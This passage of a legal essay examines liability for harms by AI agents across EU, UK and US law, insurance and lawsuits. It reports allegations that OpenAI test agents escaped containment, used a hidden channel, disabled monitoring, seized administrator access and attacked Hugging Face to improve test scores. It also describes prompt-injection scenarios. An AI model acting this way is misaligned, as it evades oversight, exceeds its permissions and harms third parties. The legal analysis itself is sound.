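- Did independent and capable testers attack it before release, and did the developer test it again after major changes?
- Did the developer monitor the model after release and investigate reports of harm?

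The bill adjusts the first question to the kind of agent. A model that works interactively with a person might need approval for each action. One that works alone within a limited area might need fixed boundaries, monitoring and a way to stop it. In either case, a court could still find a defect if a control exists but is impractical to use in real conditions. This deals with the weakness in Yao's proposed standard, which an ineffective approval step might satisfy.

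The model bill would also require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference without the finding of intent that Rule 37(e) requires. This would give developers a stronger reason to keep records, but it would also punish honest mistakes.

A developer with good safeguards could still lose. Complying with regulations or industry standards wouldn't by itself defeat a claim, and neither would matching the state of the art if the model fell short of the practices in section 7. The bill also doesn't rank its factors, so a jury would have little guidance on how to weigh, for example, a developer's excellent red-teaming against its poor monitoring.

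Open-weight developers would have particular reason to worry. A developer normally stops being the manufacturer if someone else's substantial alteration caused the harm, but not if the developer knew, or should have known, that releasing the model would enable that alteration. It is widely known that users can train the refusals out of a downloadable model, so pointing to such an alteration would rarely help the developer.

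### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states have to write it into their national laws by that date, and the old rules from 1985 still cover earlier products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, which includes AI systems. (It exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.)

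Suppose a family uses a home agent that reads their email and organises their files. A stranger sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent deletes ten years of family photographs. The family pays a specialist €3,000 to recover them and wants the developer to pay.

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. Only people, not companies, can claim. The family therefore qualifies, but a business like PocketOS or a firm whose agent paid a fraudster wouldn't.

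The family has to show that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court would consider how people could foreseeably use the agent, whether it could keep learning after release, and which cybersecurity requirements applied. Safeguards matter because they make the agent safer, but a developer that took every reasonable precaution is still liable if its agent was less safe than people were entitled to expect. An agent isn't defective just because a newer one resists prompt injection better.

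Proving a defect in a neural network could cost far more than €3,000, so the directive helps claimants. If the family presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the agent's technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the family only has to show that one is likely, and the same applies to proving that the defect caused the damage. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

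The directive doesn't offer a separate defence for a known problem that nobody can fix, so it may not help a developer to argue that nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection. Most EU countries allow a defence based on the state of scientific and technical knowledge, but only if nobody could have discovered the defect while the developer controlled the product. Researchers have written about prompt injection since 2022, so a developer could hardly say that it was undiscoverable. The developer's best argument is probably that the agent wasn't defective, because people aren't entitled to expect perfect resistance from any agent.

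The developer also can't reduce its liability to the family by blaming the stranger if a defect and the stranger's act both contributed to the damage. By contrast, a Texas company facing the attorney general can escape liability entirely when someone else misused its system. The family's own carelessness can reduce what the developer owes them, for example if they switched off a confirmation step after a clear warning.

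A developer that still controls an agent through updates after release can also be liable for defects that it introduces in an update or leaves in place by not issuing a safety update. A company that learns of a new attack in March and hasn't patched its agent by October would have a weak defense, even if the agent was as safe as anyone could expect when it was sold.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

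The UK has left the EU and isn't adopting the new directive. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for AI harms. It doesn't bind the courts, but they may well find it persuasive.

According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the taskforce expects ordinary negligence to cover most cases where no contract applies. The taskforce thinks strict product liability will probably matter only when AI is part of a physical product, such as a household appliance. The family with the deleted photographs would therefore probably have to prove carelessness in England, although they wouldn't in France.

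The taskforce considers a developer or deployer unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. But it thinks a company could be liable for harm an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless that harm was unforeseeable.

The exception for misuse that a company "should have prevented" seems likely to cover a developer whose safeguards fail against a jailbreak that has been on public forums for a year. The taskforce suggests that, when a chatbot makes a false statement, courts should look for carelessness in the design, testing and deployment decisions that allowed it, rather than in the statement itself. If courts treated agents the same way, a company's test reports would matter more than its agent's transcript.

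### Technical standards for agents

Several of these laws refer to recognised standards. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework sets out a process for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, but leaves the choice of controls to each organisation. The 2024 Generative AI Profile, which is named in the Texas law, covers prompt injection but includes little on spending caps or what an agent's credentials should allow. NIST began work on standards specifically for agents in early 2026.

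A company could therefore substantially comply with the profile and still give its agent an access token that can delete production data. It would be hard to call this reasonable care, even if the company had documented its compliance.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list includes attackers hijacking an agent's goals, agents misusing their tools or privileges, and people trusting agents too much. A deployer that gave its agent broad privileges in 2026 would struggle to argue that it had no warning of the risks. But OWASP doesn't certify companies against the list, so a claim to be "OWASP compliant" is weak evidence in court.

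AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that a company can pass or fail. The start-up that created it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for agents. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An independent auditor checks the company's controls, and testers attack the agent repeatedly while the certificate is valid.

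Repeated testing makes AIUC-1 better evidence than a policy document. The organisation behind the standard has a commercial interest in certifying customers, which weakens that evidence, but it also has reason to avoid agents that will lead to expensive claims. A court would want to see the test results as well as the certificate, and to know whether the auditor examined the permissions the agent was using when it caused harm.

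### What insurers exclude

Insurers could reward safeguards more directly than courts do, by charging careful companies less. So far, many have responded to AI by limiting what they cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes a general liability policy's cover for bodily injury, property damage, and injuries such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for injuries such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a still wider "absolute" AI exclusion for some policies that cover claims against directors or claims over professional mistakes.

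These exclusions depend on whether AI was involved in the loss, regardless of how well the company controlled the AI. A business with spending caps, approval steps and perfect logs would lose its cover just as a business without them would. The exclusions are optional for insurers, so a deployer can tell whether they apply only by checking its own policy.

A general liability policy wouldn't help much with a fraudulent payment, because it mainly covers injuries and damage to property. The small firm with the invoice agent would need to claim on its crime or cyber policy. These policies often have a low limit for losses that occur when someone is tricked into sending money. Many also require the business to confirm any change of bank details by phoning a number it already has.

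The firm's bookkeeper makes that call, so the firm should meet the condition. If the firm later let the agent update bank details by itself, the insurer could refuse to pay for a fraud that the call would have caught. A policy that covers fraud against an "employee" also may not clearly cover fraud against an agent, so the firm should ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether it does.

### What insurers demand, and whether safeguards lower the price

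Insurers can make a safeguard a condition of cover, as cyber insurance shows. As ransomware losses grew around 2020, cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers said it had discovered after a ransomware attack that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The company soon agreed to the cancellation.

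The same could happen to a business that tells an insurer "a person approves every payment" when its agent pays small invoices without approval. The answer on the application form should describe the limits the software enforces, including any that staff can turn off.

Some evidence suggests that security controls reduce cyber claims. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that systematically removed unnecessary features and access from their computers had far fewer incidents. Multi-factor authentication helped mainly when companies used it for everything important, not just for some accounts. Careful companies may also differ in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that the controls caused the whole difference.

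For AI agents, there is more evidence that safeguards affect access to insurance than that they affect its price. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Both assess a system before covering it. In early 2026 the voice AI company ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents that relied on AIUC-1 certification. These examples suggest that tested safeguards can help a company get cover that others can't, but there is no good public comparison of what similar companies pay with and without particular safeguards.

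The bookkeeping company in the Hand formula example shows why such a comparison would be valuable. At a 1% attack success rate, its expected fraud losses were $80,000 a year without reviews of new payees and $8,000 with them. An insurer that believed those figures could cut the premium by tens of thousands of dollars, far more than the $1,200 cost of the reviews.

However, the insurer has little reason to believe them yet. The 1% came from a test of 300 attacks, the company could change its model next month, and there are few past claims to check the estimate against. An insurer also has to worry about many losses at once. If 500 of its customers use agents built on the same model, one newly published jailbreak could produce claims from many of them in the same week. A spending cap makes this risk easier to insure, because the insurer can multiply the cap by the number of customers to find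 the most it could lose in a day.

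## What lawsuits over AI agents have shown so far

Courts, like insurers, have little experience with AI agents. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an agent's safeguards were adequate. The few rulings so far concern chatbots or a different legal question. Plaintiffs have made detailed allegations about missing safeguards, and companies have answered some of them, mostly in statements to the press.

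### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment during hacking tests of experimental models and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports allegations that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a hidden channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack to look for data that would improve their test scores. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

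OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in a statement quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and promised a technical report. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for complete records of what the agents did and for computing power worth $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI had agreed to neither request at the time.

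The main lawsuits over the attack on Hugging Face come from a state and a nonprofit. Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff, because California's computer crime statute lets the owner of a computer sue an intruder for compensation, including the cost of checking what the intruder changed. The state and the nonprofit didn't own the computers, so both have had to rely on other laws.

### California's complaint

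California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, not on negligence. Public nuisance covers conduct that substantially and unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of many people. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

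A negligence claim would have suited the case poorly, because the state would have had to prove an injury of a kind the law compensates, and much of the known harm is time and money that organisations spent investigating break-ins. Under the laws Bonta chose, the state can ask for an order against future harm without proving such an injury. Safeguards still matter, because a judge deciding whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable will probably weigh the testing's risks against its usefulness, much as a jury does in a negligence case.

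Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" during training and experiments. OpenAI may be able to justify part of this, because testing how well a model can hack requires one that doesn't refuse. SecureBio also tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology classifiers off. But a developer that turns off one safeguard has more reason to strengthen the others. With no classifiers, only the test environment and the people monitoring it could keep OpenAI's agents away from other companies' computers. OpenAI will therefore find it harder to answer Bonta's claim that this environment was "flawed and exploitable" and lacked proper oversight.

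He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier incidents from the complaint, involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and a German website. The RubyGems attack took place in May but became public only after July. If OpenAI didn't know about it in July, that suggests its monitoring had missed a serious incident for about two months, but doesn't prove that the company ignored a warning.

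According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or what it counted as a loss of control. Bonta would blame OpenAI for this missing information, since he alleges that it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

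Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. He cites the company's October report that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Ramakrishnan feared that safety research would be used this way. However, Bonta also attacks OpenAI for withholding information, so staying silent would not have protected the company.

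### What California wants, and OpenAI's reply

California wants an injunction, a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it operates. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices the state is challenging. According to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost. Each defendant could have to pay $2,500 for each violation.

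If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000 per defendant. OpenAI could owe more in penalties for its statements about safety than for the attack, because a court may count every copy of a misleading statement that reached the public as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. It counted more than 240,000 violations, at $1,250 each.

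OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said that since the attack it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI made these statements to reporters, and its defence in court may differ.

The first point is partly true, since Anthropic has also disclosed that its models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. But the tug case suggests that this point would be a weak defence against a negligence claim, and a problem that every lab knows about is easy to foresee.

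The new safeguards may help OpenAI more here than they would in a suit for damages. An injunction governs future conduct, so OpenAI can argue that the safeguards have made one unnecessary. California would then have to show that they aren't good enough, and a judge might have to examine them in detail.

### The nonprofit's suit

Seven weeks before California sued, a New York nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed its own complaint in the same court. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST wants an injunction against knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing such access. The complaint doesn't ask for damages. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

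LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute, and that this was an unlawful practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law. A private plaintiff can sue under that law only if it lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but money an organisation spends on the lawsuit itself doesn't count as a loss for this purpose.

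The computer crime statute's "knowingly" requirement is harder to meet. LASST alleges that the agents knowingly broke in, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness roughly means that someone strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but LASST must still prove what people at the company knew.

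LASST relies on OpenAI's decisions to turn off its cyber classifiers and to give agents tasks that they couldn't solve as intended. Those decisions might show that OpenAI accepted a risk, but they don't prove that anyone knew the agents were attacking a real company. Monitoring records could be much better evidence, for example if they show that an employee read an alert and dismissed it. An alert that nobody read suggests carelessness, which isn't enough under this statute.

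The suit appears to be the first public case that tries to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems, according to CNBC reporting that Constantin cites. An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit".

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. A person familiar with the inquiry told Axios that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC has not accused anyone yet, but it could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

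The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency apply this test to a hotel group after hackers broke into its computers three times. The judges described a cost-benefit analysis that included the probability and size of the harm and the cost of better security. This is close to the Hand formula, so evidence about an agent's safeguards would be useful in both negligence and FTC cases.

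State officials are investigating too. Fifteen attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI, and Alabama's issued a subpoena over what the office called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT in June. Its claims include negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

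### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent does

The most important ruling about agents so far is *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided on August 4, 2026. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says that Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

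Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and California's computer crime statute. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found that Amazon was likely to win (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit disagreed and cancelled the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the main holding, that when a customer gives the assistant a task on Amazon's website, it is "the user who ‘accessed’ Amazon's computers", not Perplexity. In September, the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

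OpenAI could cite this ruling against LASST, but it may not help much. Perplexity's assistant depended on a customer's directions. No customer asked for the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI gave the agents their task, so the same reasoning could make OpenAI the user. The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and California's courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of a state statute.

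The ruling could leave a gap when an agent exceeds a customer's instructions. If the same reasoning applied, the Australian man whose agent allegedly hacked a fitness studio's booking system would probably be the one who "accessed" it, but he seems to have lacked the intent the federal hacking law requires. The developer might have been able to stop the agent, but may not have accessed anything in the legal sense. The studio would probably have a better claim in negligence, where the developer's safeguards would matter regardless of who accessed the computer.

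### Two earlier decisions about chatbots

A small-claims tribunal in Canada has come closest to a finding about safeguards. Jake Moffatt, the claimant in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel.

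Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on its website. It also suggested that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal understood as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

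The ruling gives other companies little guidance on how much checking is enough, because Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked and the tribunal had no safeguards to assess. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. Moffatt won even though he had only lost money, because he claimed negligent misrepresentation, which can compensate people who lose money by relying on a careless statement. A customer could bring a similar claim if an agent quoted the wrong price. A firm whose agent paid a fraudster usually couldn't bring one against the agent's developer, because the payment didn't depend on a statement by the developer.

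In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that the app wasn't a product and that the Constitution protected its chatbots' words as speech. Federal judge Anne Conway in Florida allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The alleged defects included failures to check users' ages and to provide a way to exclude indecent content.

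That distinction would probably favour people harmed by agents. A missing spending cap or approval step is part of an agent's design, and a bank transfer doesn't look much like speech. But Judge Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she didn't decide whether the app was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide that question. The product claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* are also undecided.

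### When promises about safeguards create liability

A company can take reasonable care and still be liable for describing that care inaccurately. The bookkeeping company in the Hand formula example reviews 600 of its 10,000 yearly payments, which is enough under the formula. If its website promised that "a person approves every payment", the promise would be false for the other 9,400, and California could seek penalties under the Unfair Competition Law even if no client had lost money. A client who relied on the promise and lost money to a fraudster could sue for misrepresentation or breach of contract, and so might avoid the rule against negligence claims for pure economic loss.

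Courts generally treat "we take safety seriously" as puffery, meaning praise too vague to rely on. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made more specific promises: strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, robust monitoring, and test environments secure enough to contain its models. Lawyers can compare promises like these with logs and staffing records. OpenAI may answer that it was describing its aims or its released products, so the exact words and dates will matter.

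The FTC has already brought a case of this kind over an AI safety product. In 2024, it accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI-powered scanners detected weapons at places such as schools. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC didn't have to show that anyone had been hurt with a weapon the scanners missed.

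Companies could respond by saying less about their safeguards, but California's SB 53 limits how far the largest developers can do this. It requires them to publish their safety frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Other companies can reduce the risk by claiming only what their tests showed, because those claims remain true after someone finds a new attack.

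A promise can also become false after a company makes it. If the bookkeeping company truthfully promised human approval on its website in March but let its agent start paying small bills alone in May, the website would be wrong from May. Whoever changes an agent's permissions should therefore check what the company has told its customers and insurer.

### Which safeguards plaintiffs say were missing

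The table keeps the allegations apart from the companies' answers and the rulings.

| Safeguard that was allegedly missing | Case | Company's answer | Ruling by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers during hacking tests | California and LASST against OpenAI | California singles out OpenAI, and LASST's suit has no merit | None known |
| Secure test environments and effective monitoring | California against OpenAI | OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards since July | None known |
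| Age checks and content controls | *Garcia* | The app is not a product, and its output is speech | Most claims could continue, then the parties settled |
| Checks on a chatbot's accuracy | *Moffatt* | The correct policy was on the website | The airline did not take reasonable care |

In the OpenAI cases, nobody had to jailbreak a model, and the plaintiffs mostly object to how OpenAI contained and monitored its agents. Unlike many plaintiffs, they can also point out that OpenAI already used the missing safeguard, cyber classifiers, in its released models, so OpenAI can't easily say that the technology didn't exist. PocketOS's hosting provider would have the same difficulty with delayed deletions. A company that omits a safeguard it uses elsewhere needs a specific reason, and OpenAI's might be that it needed to measure what its models could do.

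If the plaintiffs win, the judge will still have to decide what to order. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to have a reasonable data security programme, because the order didn't specify what the laboratory had to do. A California judge wouldn't have to follow that decision, but an order to use "adequate safeguards" would have the same problem. A more enforceable order might forbid hacking tests on any computer with internet access, or require someone to be on duty who can stop the agents. The judge would need evidence about how well each measure works, and could make the first detailed ruling on an agent's safeguards.

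## Whether reasonable care should be a defence at all

Suppose a cold store keeps vaccines for local clinics and uses an AI agent to adjust the cooling. One night the agent follows instructions hidden in an email and sets the temperature too low, ruining $300,000 worth of one clinic's vaccines. Independent testers had spent weeks attacking the agent, and the developer had fixed every weakness they found, but the attacker used an unpublished method. The cold store's alarm worked, but the vaccines froze before anyone arrived.

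The clinic would probably lose a negligence suit, because the developer and the cold store both took reasonable care. The clinic would then bear a loss it could not have prevented. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay the clinic no matter how good its safeguards were.

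### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence mainly because general-purpose models do a lot of good for people who never pay the developer. If a developer must pay for all the harm its model causes but earns only part of the benefit, it will hold back some things that are worth offering.

Suppose a model teaches a beginner enough programming to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft because the model's lessons made it possible. Or suppose users ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine, and a few use the answers to harm themselves. A developer that had to pay every time would train the model to refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if its decision to let the model answer was unjustified.

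Supporters of strict liability, including the law professor Gabriel Weil, reply that governments can subsidise AI that benefits others. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about the medicine. The developer would receive the subsidy whether or not the model answered, but would risk a lawsuit only if it did. An effective subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and no legislature is likely to design one.

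This argument is stronger for models that answer questions than for many agents. The cold store gets most of the benefit of its cooling agent and can pay for it, so the developer could add the cost of accidents to the price.

Negligence also covers more situations than product liability. OpenAI hadn't sold anyone the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so rules about defective products might not apply to them, but the duty to take reasonable care doesn't depend on a sale.

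Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on socially useful AI. He told Axios that negligence can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

### The case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, its owner must pay, however careful they were. The law treats such activities as "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and create large risks that care doesn't remove.

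Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity counts as abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Weil argues that training frontier models is uncommon because it takes so much computing power. He expects the dispute to be about how much risk remains after reasonable care.

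Courts may also resist because they have generally applied this rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gun maker, Oregon's supreme court required the danger to come from the activity itself rather than from somebody's improper use. This requirement would be a problem for the victim of a jailbreak, though less so for someone whom an agent harmed on its own initiative.

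Weil also makes an economic argument, which depends on the difference between how carefully someone does something and how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a long route to the shops because it is prettier. A jury will ask whether he drove carefully, but probably not whether the extra miles were worth the risk to pedestrians. If he had to pay for every accident, he would have to consider that second question himself.

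Weil argues that a developer could take every known precaution and still release a model that behaves in ways "that current science cannot predict or prevent". He thinks negligence law can't deal with this, because a court could not name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Stanciuc reported that Weil also warned that an agent might act in a way that would be criminal for a human and leave its victim with nobody to sue.

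There is also an argument from fairness. *Just Strict Liability* argues that people can wrong others by giving a human task to a machine that can't perceive or respond as a person would, even if the decision to do so was reasonable. They should therefore compensate anyone the machine harms. On this view, the clinic deserves payment because somebody else chose to put an agent in charge of its vaccines.

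### Two proposals for strict liability

In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. By contrast, the Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking agents would protect developers who had reasonable safeguards.

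The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a narrower model bill, separate from the institute's product liability bill. It would impose strict liability on frontier developers only if their models caused one of the following, in a single event or over 12 months:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injuries to at least 500 people
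- at least $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and capable of causing such harm. Businesses that deploy these models would be exempt, and developers couldn't use contracts to make customers cover their liability. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or modified versions of it.

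These thresholds exempt ordinary software companies from the bill, but they also exclude almost everyone an agent is likely to hurt. A family that lost a relative would have to prove negligence or a defect if 99 people died, but not if 100 did, even though the developer had taken the same risk in both cases.

### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine is a middle course within negligence law. If an agent did something plainly wrong, such as stealing from a stranger, that would be enough to get the victim's case to a jury, though the victim would still have to prove that the agent caused the injury.

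The idea comes from *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened. The law professor Anat Lior gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court could reasonably infer fault from that without examining the car's software.

Courts could let a jury infer carelessness from behaviour that contradicts what the developer intended, as well as from conduct resembling a crime or an intentional tort and from clear breaches of safety expectations. In each case, the jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. In a stronger version of the doctrine, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

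Ramakrishnan thinks this achieves most of what strict liability would in such cases, because a serious malfunction is good evidence of carelessness. That seems right if an agent starts defrauding customers during routine work. It is less convincing for the vaccines, because even a very resistant agent may sometimes follow planted instructions. One successful attack is therefore weak evidence that the developer was careless.

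AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains that a 2025 Rhode Island bill would make a developer liable to non-users for AI conduct that would be negligent or intentional if a person did it. The developer could therefore have to pay even if it had taken considerable care.

### The frozen vaccines under each rule

| Rule | What the clinic must prove | Effect of the good safeguards | Likely result |
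|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The developer omitted a reasonable precaution that would have saved the vaccines | A defence, if the jury finds them reasonable | The developer pays nothing |
| Malfunction doctrine | The agent clearly malfunctioned and ruined the vaccines | The jury can consider them | The case may reach a jury, but the developer has a good chance of winning |
| Stronger malfunction doctrine | The same | The developer must prove that they were reasonable | The developer's test records and logs probably decide the case |
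| CLAIM Act draft | The developer's agent caused the harm | No defence | The developer probably pays $300,000 |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Catastrophic harm | No defence to a catastrophe | The bill doesn't apply, so the clinic must rely on existing law |

The clinic might also have a claim under its contract with the cold store, whichever rule applied to the developer.

### Whether care can reduce the risk enough

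Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's claim that negligence law can't deal with model behaviour that can't be prevented, arguing that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that admitted it couldn't make a dangerous model safer but released it anyway might even face punitive damages.

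This is a good answer for models that are too dangerous to release, but it doesn't help people harmed by an agent that was worth releasing despite some remaining risk. If the cooling agent saves a lot of electricity and damages very few vaccines, releasing it was reasonable and the clinic gets nothing. Weil is right that a negligence rule leaves these losses with the victims.

Whether reasonable care is a defence matters more if many accidents happen despite good safeguards. Investigators could replay a large sample of incidents with additional safeguards switched on and count how many would still have happened. If an affordable precaution would have prevented nearly all of them, a negligence rule would leave few victims uncompensated because the developer had taken reasonable care.

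Fairly simple safeguards could have prevented some of the best-known incidents. A delay on deletions would have protected PocketOS's database, and an approval step could have caught Heyneman's sponsorship deal. But journalists may be more likely to report accidents that involve an obvious mistake, so these cases don't show how common unavoidable accidents are.

### Whether victims can prove what a developer failed to do

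The Future of Life Institute calls proving negligence an "impossible burden", because developers make decisions about design, training and safety in private. Ramakrishnan thinks this is too pessimistic. In cases about car accidents, courts examine a manufacturer's policies, release decisions and accident rates, and they could do the same with an AI developer. The Raine family has already alleged that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week.

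He accepts that finding evidence can be expensive and that experts may be hard to hire. Many people who understand frontier models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in those companies. Independent testing groups rely on developers for access to models, so they have a reason not to testify against the developers.

A clinic that lost $300,000 could spend much of that amount on experts, so the rule matters most for claims of this size. The malfunction doctrine would make it cheaper to reach a jury, although the clinic might still need an expert to answer the developer's evidence. Strict liability would remove the dispute about care.

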